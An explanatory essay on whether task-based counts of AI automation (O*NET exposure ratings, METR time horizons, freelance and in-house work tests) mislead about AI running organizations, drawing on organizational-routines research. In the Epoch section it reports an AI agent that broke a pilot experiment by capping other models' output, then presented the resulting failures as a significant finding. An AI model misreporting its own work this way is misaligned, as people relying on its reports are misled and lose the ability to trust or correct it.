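# Why counting automatable tasks may misjudge how close AI is to running organizations

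## What the argument from task counts claims

Many estimates of how far artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced rest on counts of tasks. A researcher takes a list of the tasks people do in their jobs, judges whether AI could do or greatly speed up each one, and adds or averages the results. Suppose someone made such a count for a wholesale firm with forty employees and found that AI could do nearly every task, including drafting supply contracts, reconciling accounts, answering customers and planning deliveries. Whether AI could run the firm would still be a separate question, because running it means keeping it in business for years, through late shipments and lost customers.

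Drawing a conclusion about the firm from the finding about tasks may be roughly right, since a firm's work is in some sense just what its people do, but it depends on assumptions about how tasks make up an organization. Some of these assumptions, if false, would make AI look closer to running organizations than it is, and another would make it look further away.

The researchers who construct the counts do not always take this step. The economist Alex Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the best-known count, which Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in 2023, concerned AI's capacity to play a part in a job rather than take it over. Readers often miss the difference. When Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, published a ranking of occupations by "exposure" (roughly, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or substantially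 speed up), many people took it for a forecast of job losses. Karpathy's scores came from a language model's rating of how digital each job was, and he warned on his website against reading them as a forecast.

### Tasks, jobs and organizations

A task is a unit of work with a describable output, such as an invoice or a delivery schedule. A job is a set of tasks for which one person receives a wage. Imas gives the example of a project manager, who comes up with ideas, gets feedback from team members, puts together presentations and approves time sheets. An organization is a group of actors who divide work among themselves and combine the results to pursue a common aim. Much of its work consists of routines, which are recurring patterns of action that several people carry out together. Organizational competence is the ability to keep an organization achieving its aims over time, which includes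 coordinating its parts, adapting to change and dealing with outsiders.

The argument concerns AI agents, models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these tools include memory, a computer interface and web browsers, and users often state the goal in ordinary language.

Most task counts for the United States start from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a public database that covers nearly 1,000 occupations. Workers and occupation experts fill in the questionnaires that supply its data. The current release of O*NET's *Task Statements* has 18,838 entries, each tied to exactly one occupation. An entry is "core" if its relevance is at least 67 percent and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0; the rest are "supplemental".

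Such a list can cover a good deal of management. O*NET's *Chief Executives* has 31 tasks, among them appointing department heads, negotiating contracts with suppliers, and coordinating functions among departments and sites. Task lists therefore include at least some of the work of running an organization. But if an AI agent could do each of the 31 tasks on request, someone would still have to decide which of them the firm needed this week, notice that a budget cut had broken a promise to a supplier, and get the department heads to go along with the new plan. Parts of this work appear in the list, but fitting the tasks together is not listed as a task itself, so a perfect score on all 31 would not show whether the agent could do it.

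### Three meanings of running an organization

A 2024 Axios article, *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, described five levels of progress that OpenAI had defined internally. The last was AI that can do the work of an organization, a description that fits at least three different achievements.

An AI agent might work as a member of an existing organization, in something like a position, with colleagues, a manager and limits on what it may decide. People would do the rest of the work. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) mention Anthropic's Claude Tag as an early "AI colleague" of this kind. This is the loosest sense of "running" an organization, but if agents filled most of the positions in a firm, they would be doing much of the work that keeps it going.

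Alternatively, AI might direct an organization that has a human staff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had this in mind in November 2025 when he said he would be ashamed if another big company had an AI chief executive before OpenAI did. Eight months later, according to The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*, he said that people do not want an AI boss. His second remark concerns whether employees will accept their manager, which a score for ability would not measure. AI management of people has already been tried on a small scale, at a San Francisco store where Anthropic's model Claude managed employees, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*.

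Finally, AI might operate an organization with no people in it. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs, though he gives only a 25 percent chance that his sketch is roughly right. Such organizations need not appear at the same time as ones where AI directs people, or after them. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the coming years, corporations without human workers exist by 2032 but are mostly gimmicks. Over the following years, companies with a human board, some human employees and effectively no human managers spread instead. Many firms in the story keep people for physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s.

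The same count may be a good guide to one of these achievements but not to another. An agent that joins an existing firm receives tasks that someone else has already defined, and colleagues can handle whatever those tasks leave out, so its situation is fairly close to what the list describes. An agent that directs people has to define much of the work itself. In an organization with no people, no colleagues can fill such gaps, but much of the list may no longer apply. For example, one of the chief executive's 31 tasks is directing human resources activities, which presupposes human employees.

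### The four premises

Written out, a task count is a weighted sum:

C = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the score for the first task (say, 1 if AI can do it and 0 if it cannot), w₁ is that task's weight, and the weights add up to 1. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of this type, uses weights because a simple average would give an occasional task the same importance as one that fills the working day.

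Getting from C to a claim about how close AI is to running an organization requires four premises. The n tasks must include what the organization does (coverage). Test scores must also hold at work (transfer). Adding must be the right way to combine the scores (addition). The organization that AI would run must have the same tasks and weights as today's (fixed design).

Doubts about coverage are as old as the modern counts. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, recall that in 2023 Eloundou and her co-authors did not know how far an occupation breaks down into tasks, or whether a task list systematically omits skills that competent work tacitly requires. Eloundou and her co-authors conceded that their analysis would largely fail if the breakdown misrepresented most work. Lund and colleagues think that a list captures what people can itemize and misses the "connective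 tissue" between the items. A longer list could add tasks that the compilers forgot, but not know-how that nobody can state or work that exists only in the relation between two people's tasks.

If coverage fails and AI does worse at the unlisted work than at the listed work, C overstates how close AI is to running organizations. The second condition is an assumption, but a plausible one, because work that people cannot easily describe is also hard to explain to an AI agent and hard to test.

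Transfer can fail even if the list is complete. Barres and colleagues distinguish a task's technical difficulty, which remains when the worker already has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act, from its organizational difficulty, which arises when the worker must first find these or obtain them from others. In their example, a human resources employee has to determine the official service date of a group of workers after a merger. The calculation is trivial, and a typical test would supply the facts and ask for the date. On the job, the employee may have to gather those facts from a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. The sources may conflict, some of the information may be confidential, and with a deadline close, it matters whom the employee asks first.

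The two difficulties vary independently. A fully specified engineering problem may be very hard yet pose no organizational difficulty, and test scores on such problems should carry over well to the workplace. When scores do not carry over, they again mostly overstate how well AI would do at work, because the test leaves out an obstacle that is present there. There are exceptions, since workplaces sometimes offer help that tests do not, such as a colleague to ask or a second attempt.

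Adding up task scores can overstate or understate how close AI is to doing a whole job. In a weighted sum, a better score on one task raises the total by the same amount whatever the other scores are. Imas calls the assumption behind this separability, meaning that automating task A has no effect on the productivity of task B. He thinks it is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs, and gives the examples of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat. If a job has twenty equally weighted tasks, an AI that can do nineteen of them scores 95 percent, but if the product is worthless without the twentieth, the AI alone produces nothing of value.

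Task counts can understate how close AI is to running organizations when different abilities make up for each other's gaps. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model a small economy in which coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and writers the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding skill a and average writing skill b, or 2/(1/a + 1/b), which is low if either skill is low. A coder alone gets 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does a writer alone. Together, they average 5 in both skills, so their competence is 5. Scoring them separately and averaging the results would give only 1.8. In the paper, team members can be specialized AI models as well as people, so two models with opposite weaknesses could together do far better than the average of their scores suggests.

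The remaining problem is that a task count treats the design of organizations as fixed. People built today's organizations around human limits, and AI may not need to do all the tasks that resulted. Lund and colleagues observe that a fixed list does not allow for AI changing which tasks exist or how work flows between them. In Dwarkesh's example, a chief executive today learns about the company through filtered reports and dashboards because one person cannot absorb everything that happens in it, whereas a central AI might learn directly from whatever its copies had seen. O*NET lists both preparing and reviewing reports among chief executives' tasks. An AI that was mediocre at either would score lower in a task count, but that weakness might not matter in a firm without such reports.

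If fixed design fails, C may understate how near AI is to running an organization of some new kind. This is uncertain because a redesigned organization could shed old tasks but also acquire new ones that no current list contains, such as checking the work of thousands of agents. Barres and colleagues expect that a swarm of agents with different roles and knowledge would still have to settle who knows what, who may override whom and who signs off, and that faster work could make this harder. Dwarkesh expects copies of one model to communicate with almost no misunderstanding. They disagree about how much of the difficulty of organizing comes from human limits and how much comes from dividing work at all.

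### Level and pace

Everything so far concerns the level, or how close AI is at a given moment. A forecaster also wants to know the pace, or how fast the remaining distance is shrinking. A count can be wrong about one and right about the other. If C were always twenty points too high, it would overstate the level but still give the correct pace. C would overstate the pace too if it rose quickly because AI was improving at well-specified tasks, while AI's ability to work within an organization hardly improved.

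A task count can also understate the pace of change, because it rises in small steps and organizations may not change that way. Imas argues that a firm has a much stronger incentive to pay for automating a task when it is the last one that still requires an employee, since only then does it save the whole wage. In a job of twenty tasks, each task that becomes automatable raises the count by five percentage points, but a reader of his newsletter inferred that firms would wait until nineteen had become automatable elsewhere, and that the job would then disappear suddenly.

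Imas, Koh and Legg's model, which they present as a set of scenarios rather than a forecast, produces both gradual and sudden change. In one run, they raise the AI's two task skills from 3 to 3.4 inside a firm that employs both people and AI, and the number of human specialists falls smoothly to zero. A task count would track that change reasonably well. In another run, they hold both task skills at 4, so a count of those skills would not change, and raise only the AI's ability to coordinate, from 0.80 to 1.04. Near 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than firms made up of people, and the number of specialists employed drops from twelve to zero at once.

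## How automatable tasks are counted, and what the counts show

Economists usually call the weighted sum C for a single job (each task's weight times its score, added up) the job's exposure. Suppose a job consists of ten equally important tasks and AI can do nine of them. Each task has a weight of 0.1, so the job's exposure is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, or 90 percent.

Weighting tasks unequally can change the result a good deal. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, report that Eloundou and her co-authors either weighted all tasks equally or gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Under the second scheme, if six of the ten tasks are core and AI fails only at one of these, the tasks it can do have a combined weight of 14 out of 16, so exposure is 87.5 percent.

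Bouquet and Sheffi weight tasks by how often workers do them. O*NET records this frequency on a seven-point scale, which they convert into times per year, such as 260 for a daily task. If workers do the nine automatable tasks daily and the tenth three times a day, or 780 times a year, exposure falls to 2,340 out of 3,120, or 75 percent. If they do the tenth once a year, exposure is above 99.9 percent.

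That last figure would be misleading if the yearly task were negotiating the contract on which the rest of the year's work depends. O*NET does not record how long tasks take, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that every task takes the same amount of time each time someone does it. They acknowledge that this may give too little weight to rare tasks that take a long time. A fair amount of senior managers' work probably consists of such tasks.

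### Ratings of task descriptions

*GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and her co-authors, set the pattern for exposure ratings. Raters read the description of a task and judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a worker spends on it, either directly or with extra software built around the model. The paper estimated that roughly 80 percent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by AI.

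Such a rating is a judgment about a task's description and doesn't require a model to attempt the task. It also requires less of AI than doing the whole task. If all ten tasks in the example originally took equally long and AI halved the time on the nine, the worker would still need 55 percent of the original hours.

Researchers have since tried to rate the different obstacles to automating a task separately. In *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) grade each piece of work on the reasoning and physical action it requires and on the rules that restrict AI's part in it. They also split compound tasks. For example, "Diagnose and repair heating systems" includes a diagnosis, which takes harder reasoning but is purely digital, and a repair, which takes easier reasoning but requires physical work. Three language models classified the resulting 23,850 pieces of work.

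Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga find that 40.2 percent of labor time in the United States goes to work that needs no physical action, faces no professional or legal barrier, and demands at most what they call contextual judgment, where two workers might produce different but equally valid results. Rules, mostly professional standards and statutes, block AI from a further 19.6 percent. The first figure depends heavily on where they set the limit of AI's reasoning. It would have been higher if they had decided that AI could also manage the next level, expert synthesis.

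They also explicitly assume in their count that today's occupations and firm boundaries stay as they are. Even under that assumption, ratings differ. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite a 2026 comparison by Gimbel and colleagues, which found that seven leading exposure measures agreed least about the most exposed occupations.

### Records of what people use AI for

In 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory used millions of conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude to build a measure of "observed exposure", which scores a task by whether people actually use Claude for it. As Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga recount, language models could in theory help with 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude's actual use covered only 33 percent.

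Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga attribute the gap to physical and regulatory barriers and to people still learning how to use AI. People may also be using other companies' models for some of the missing work. The 33 percent is therefore a poor estimate of what AI could do. It may also overstate AI's contribution, because someone who asks Claude for help with a task may get a bad answer or do most of the work themselves. In an earlier study of Claude conversations, Handa and colleagues (2025) found that 57 percent of use assisted people rather than automating their work.

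Observed use seems to be a better guide to change in the labor market than theoretical exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure predicted which occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow or shrink, while the ratings from Eloundou and her co-authors did not on their own. This is a modest success, since the Bureau's projections are themselves forecasts.

### Answers that experienced workers would accept

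A more direct method is to have models do the tasks and have people who know the work rate the results. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* with 41 language models and 6,648 O*NET tasks. They collected up to two concrete text examples of each task and had five of the models complete each example. Workers with relevant experience then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would view them, producing more than 60,000 evaluations.

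A score of 7 means that an answer is just good enough to use without edits, 8 that it matches an average worker's, and 9 that it is better than an average worker's. Across all models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 49.7 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. Answers that were useful after editing scored between 4 and 6 and did not count as sufficient, although many would presumably have saved a worker time.

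These averages combine strong and weak models. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

The tasks, however, were not a random sample of work. Mertens and colleagues first had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, go through O*NET, and kept only tasks on which it estimated that a language model would save at least 10 percent of the time. They kept partly physical tasks if these involved a substantial amount of text. This screening affected the results by job family, where legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8 percent, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, at 69 percent. The study included only the repair tasks that a model could attempt in writing, so the higher rate does not show that language models are better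 at repair work than at legal work.

The researchers found that AI progress resembles a rising tide, which lifts performance on short and long tasks alike, rather than a crashing wave, which suddenly makes a narrow range of tasks feasible. When a task took a person ten times as long, the AI success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower, and newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

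Mertens and colleagues project that if progress continues at the recent pace, leading models will complete most of these tasks at minimally sufficient quality by 2030, with success rates of 88 to 97 percent depending on the task's length. For superior quality, the range is 78 to 91 percent. They regard the projection as an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. It covers only the kind of work that passed the screening, not all the work in an economy, let alone running a firm.

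The same data can make progress look fast or slow, depending on the measure. When a model succeeds at 60 percent of tasks, doubling the length of a task lowers its success rate by only about two percentage points. Success rates were rising by 7.9 to 10 points a year, enough to offset four or five doublings. Mertens and colleagues can therefore report both that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months and that the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. A firm that cares how often it must redo work would find the failure-rate figure more useful.

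### Whole deliverables

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, compares finished work by models, such as reports and designs, with that of people in 44 occupations. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI agents onto O*NET's categories. GDPval had the broadest coverage, even though their analysis included only 220 of its tasks, but it touched fewer than half of the domains of work.

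The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses a more commercial standard. It takes projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and measures the share on which evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

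This is a very large change in thirteen months, and it is stronger evidence about work than a rise in an exposure rating would be, because the AI had to deliver the whole product. It is less clear how much the underlying ability changed, because an agent whose projects all fall slightly short scores zero, and a moderate improvement in quality can then make many of them acceptable at once. The index also does not measure whether an AI could find and keep clients or choose among their projects, because a freelance project begins after a client has decided what to order.

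### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses an AI agent's ability as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks at which the agent would succeed half the time. To find it, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on each task six times, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

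A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

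Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions, and a program can usually check the result. The people METR times also start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

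In early 2026, the best models began to exceed what the test could reliably measure. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The test had few very long tasks, and METR had to guess how long many of them would take a human. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

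METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to figures from The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the latest horizon for models including GPT-6 Astra is about a working week and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

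The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. A forty-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

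Steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete may also hide uneven progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and concluded that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone extending the trend has to decide which of these the next tenfold increase will resemble.

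Models did worse on the new METR tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such task, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

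Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks that its employees regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, while Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

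The missing 35 percent could be the hard part. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Much of the experiment may have been done correctly, but a colleague who trusted the conclusion would have been worse off than one who had no report.

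*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reports results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but when analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher.

No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch maintains the test. Hong and her colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI can do tends to leave the ones it fails. Epoch is also a single organization that mostly does research, so its results may not apply to, say, an accounting firm.

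### Why counts of the same models diverge

| Count | Tasks | Judge | Passing mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rating, Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga | O*NET tasks, split into smaller pieces | Three language models | AI could save half the time | 40.2% of labor time |
| Worker ratings, Mertens and colleagues | Text-based O*NET tasks | Experienced workers | Usable without edits | 60% of answers |
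| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | Evaluators with a professional's work to compare | At least as good | 41.3% of projects |
| Time horizon, METR | Mostly software tasks | Mostly automatic checks | Success half the time | About a working week |
| Epoch's test, Hong | Epoch's own work | Epoch, by hand | Every requirement | No tasks |

Some of the divergence comes from the choice of tasks. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks for AI agents concentrate on computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6 percent of American employment. They estimate that management is 88 percent digital, but only 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples come from it. They suspect that developers favor work that is easy to specify and check. If so, the benchmarks provide the least evidence about the work that matters most to running an organization.

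The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 tasks, but it trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points in Epoch's work. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and consider it a mistake to select fields by O*NET category or share of the economy. Their approach makes sense for tracking the best models, but it makes the average less useful for judging an ordinary firm, which also has to do work that nobody would pay for an expensive model to do.

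The same output can receive different scores depending on who or what judges it. METR reports that agents score substantially lower when it evaluates their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. Code may pass its tests, for example, even if no colleague could maintain it. Human judges can be lenient too, and the workers in Mertens and colleagues' study did not have to use the answers they approved. Replacing them with AI judges could introduce a different bias, since Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work.

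Changing the passing mark alone has a large effect on the results. In Mertens and colleagues' study, 60 percent of the answers succeed, but only 27 percent do if they have to be better than an average worker's. In Epoch's test, a model can meet most of the requirements without completing any tasks. The right standard depends on how the work will be used. Partial success may be worth paying for if an employee will check the draft anyway, but an organization with no people would need work that is usable as it stands, or other AIs that could reliably repair it.

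Finally, tests differ in how much information they give the AI before it starts. METR's instructions are complete by design, and Mertens and colleagues' examples came as written text, while Epoch's tasks leave more of the context for the model to find. Barres and colleagues illustrated the difficulty of finding context in an organization with the employee looking for a service date.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that the effect could be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons for models of similar ability. At a success rate of 80 percent, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Missing context is only one possible reason for the gap. Naam had to estimate the METR-style horizons from a general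 index of AI capability, and he addresses the objections that this index may be unsuitable and that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even if the true ratio were a tenth as large, an agent that could do a day's well-specified work would manage only two or three hours of the work that people at these companies give it. In an established firm, much of the missing context comes from colleagues, who know from long practice what to pass on and to whom.

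## Organizational routines: competence held by a group

Much of what colleagues learn from working together takes the form of routines. If an organization's competence consists largely of such routines, an accurate list of everything each employee does individually could still omit part of that competence.

### What counts as a routine

*Microfoundations of Routines and Capabilities* (Felin, Foss and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard definition of routines as "repetitive, recognizable patterns of interdependent actions, carried out by multiple actors". Suppose that whenever stock runs low at the wholesale firm, a warehouse clerk tells the buyer. The buyer reorders and warns the sales staff, who stop promising next-day delivery. Each step makes sense only because of the others, and the firm repeats them every few weeks.

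One task in this example is writing the purchase order, which one person or one AI can do alone. The routine is the whole pattern, including the warnings. The two are easy to confuse. *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2021) notes that people carry out routines to get something done for the organization, such as setting prices or collecting garbage, and "setting prices" sounds like a task.

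A habit belongs to one person. A clerk may have a habit of checking the shelves each morning, but it becomes part of an organizational routine only if others act on what the clerk finds.

Written procedures describe how a routine should go, but practice often departs from them. Cohen, Burkhart and colleagues (1996) point out in *Routines and Other Recurring Action Patterns of Organizations* that employees can bring an organization to a halt by "working to rule", or doing only what the procedures say. Feldman and colleagues mention Lucy Suchman's 1983 study of filing in triplicate, a procedure with seven clearly defined steps. In practice the filing quickly became complicated, and people had to use their judgment to make it look, in the end, as if they had followed the steps.

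Labor economists use "routine" in yet another sense, for work that follows explicit rules closely enough for a programmer to write them down. Hiring is an organizational routine in most firms, but much of it, such as judging an interview, is not routine work in this sense. Evidence that computers took over routine work in past decades therefore does not show that they can take over organizational routines.

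### From saving attention to storing knowledge

The idea of organizational routines began as a claim about the limits of human attention. Feldman and colleagues recount that in 1958 James March and Herbert Simon described "performance programs," fixed responses that people learn to give to a defined stimulus. A clerk with such a program doesn't have to search for options when a familiar kind of order arrives. In 1963, Richard Cyert and March argued that standard operating procedures let firms make decisions despite uncertainty. If saving thought were all that routines did, an AI with ample attention might do without many of them.

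Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave routines a larger role in their 1982 book on economic change. They compared routines to genes because firms differ in their routines, and these differences affect which firms survive. They also called routines truces because routines keep people with conflicting interests from fighting over repeated work. They argued that a firm "remembers by doing", storing its knowledge in its routines.

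On this view, a firm keeps its knowledge by using it. What one employee knows is effective only together with the files, the equipment and, above all, what the other employees know. A clerk at the wholesale firm may know that a certain mark on an order means "call the customer first", but this is useful only while the sales staff keep making the mark. If the firm stopped taking such orders for a few years, it could lose the ability to handle them even if nobody left and it kept every manual.

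Routines can also outlast the people who developed them. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organizations as learning by turning inferences from their history into routines that guide behavior. A new buyer who always orders from two suppliers may be acting on a lesson from a supplier's bankruptcy that nobody at the firm remembers. The lesson may be out of date, in which case the firm would do better without the routine.

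The comparison with genes has limits. Cohen and colleagues report a 1995 workshop at which seven researchers, including Winter, tried to agree on what routines are. Roger Burkhart objected that organizations keep changing their routines throughout their lives, while an organism's genes are fixed. Massimo Warglien argued that a company spreading a successful practice to another site writes a description of it, such as a flow chart, from which people there develop their own routine rather than copying the original. Giovanni Dosi and Luigi Marengo thought the company does replicate the routine and the description is only a means of doing so. If Warglien is right, people already rebuild routines from incomplete descriptions, so an AI that takes over a routine would be attempting something fairly ordinary.

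### The pattern and its performances

Martha Feldman spent about 1,750 hours over four years in the housing department of a large American state university, following five routines that the department repeated annually. She reports in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (2000) that most of them were changing substantially, although she had expected to find stability.

Before the autumn term, for instance, 10,000 students moved into a dozen residence halls over three days, which caused long traffic jams. The department arranged with the city police to make the streets one-way, and gave each family thirty minutes to unload. In the following years it made further improvements, such as moving the carpet sellers who blocked the entrances. Then the athletic department, without telling the housing officials, scheduled a home football game for the day students were due to start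 arriving, and the officials had to change the move-in dates.

Feldman distinguishes several ways people respond to a routine's last outcome. They repair the routine if it failed or caused new problems, as with the football game. They expand it if it opened up new possibilities, and they try to improve it if it falls short of their ideals. The hall directors, for example, were unhappy with how the department charged students for damaged rooms, because parents paid too readily and the students never had to face what they had done. One director began inspecting each room with its residents before they left, and by the end of the study all the directors did. An evaluator who checked only whether the bills were correct and paid would have seen no need for the change.

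In 2003, Feldman and Brian Pentland introduced two terms to explain how a routine can change and remain the same routine. Its ostensive aspect is the general idea of it, which lets people say "now we are doing hiring". Its performative aspect is what particular people do at particular times and places. Feldman and colleagues stress that a routine needs both, because people could not recognize or repeat a pattern without some idea of it, and nothing would happen unless someone acted. A rater who judges whether AI could "hire staff" has only the general idea to work from. An AI doing the work would have to fill this year's openings from this year's applicants, alongside colleagues who remember how hiring went last year.

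### A hiring routine, task by task

The housing department hired about 350 students a year to live in the halls as staff. At first each hall did its own hiring, and a student who applied to several could receive several offers. A central administrator then redesigned the process. Written as a task list, the new version would look roughly like this:

1. Hold information meetings and give out applications.
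2. Show applicants around the buildings, and record which ones they prefer.
3. Teach two classes, and rate the applicants during group exercises.
4. Add up the ratings, and send everyone above a cutoff on to their preferred buildings.
5. Interview the remaining applicants in each building.
6. Choose the applicants that each building wants.
7. Compare the buildings' choices and settle conflicts.
8. Make each successful applicant one offer.

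The list of tasks does not show how one person's work sets off or limits another's. Current staff rate applicants in the classes, and those ratings determine whom the building directors meet. A director who has found the right person still cannot make an offer, because another building may want the same applicant.

The list also doesn't show how people handle unusual cases. Early in Feldman's fieldwork, staff discussed an applicant who had lived in their hall and whom they knew as a "partyer". They expected him to go on partying, which would be a problem, but they also thought he would get along with residents some other staff did not relate to well. They hired him. Whether this was a good choice depended on who else was on the team, so an evaluator could not have judged it from his application.

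The redesign produced staff of more uniform quality, which pleased the central administrators. But the building directors preferred teams whose members had different strengths, and they started to bypass the official process to get them. An AI that had learned the routine from its official description would not have known that the directors were bypassing it, or that some of its most experienced colleagues disliked the official version.

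The more uniform staff also made it possible to train some of them as specialists in problems such as eating disorders. When a staff member later suspected that a resident had bulimia, they contacted the hall's specialist, who consulted an outside expert and urged the resident to get medical care. Both did what the new system required. But the building director, who might have used the incident to help the other residents cope, learned of it only at the end of the year, when the resident refused to move out. In a case before there were specialists, the director had known from the start and held meetings to inform and support the staff.

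Someone could now add "tell the building director" to the list. Many omissions can be fixed this way after they cause trouble, so a task list may describe a routine more accurately over time. It would still lag behind the routine, because the people involved keep changing what they do.

### Two players and six cards

Routines are hard to observe, and most formed before anyone studied them. Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan therefore had pairs of people develop new ones by playing a game in a laboratory, and reported the results in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994). Massimo Egidi repeated the experiment in Trento and describes the game in detail in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (1994).

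The game uses the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and the 2, 3 and 4 of clubs. Each of the two players holds one card, two cards lie face down, and two lie face up, in positions called Up and Target. The players win a hand by getting the 2 of hearts into the Target position. They take turns either passing or swapping their card for one on the board. One player, the Colorkeeper, may swap with the Target only if the color of the card there stays the same, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if the number does. Neither can see the other's card or tell the other what to do. They earn a joint payoff, which is larger the faster they finish.

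Suppose the 4 of clubs is on the Target. The Colorkeeper can replace it with the 2 of clubs, and the Numberkeeper can then replace that with the 2 of hearts. Or the Numberkeeper can play the 4 of hearts first, and the Colorkeeper can then play the 2 of hearts. Both ways take two moves, but the players must settle on the same one, and each can infer the other's plan only from the cards and the other's moves.

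Cohen and Bacdayan found that the pairs developed interlocking patterns of action with the main characteristics of organizational routines. They regard routines as a major source of speed and reliability, but also of poor performance when people automatically apply them in the wrong situation. According to Cohen and colleagues, the players were reasonably competent after only about ten hands, in which each had made roughly thirty moves.

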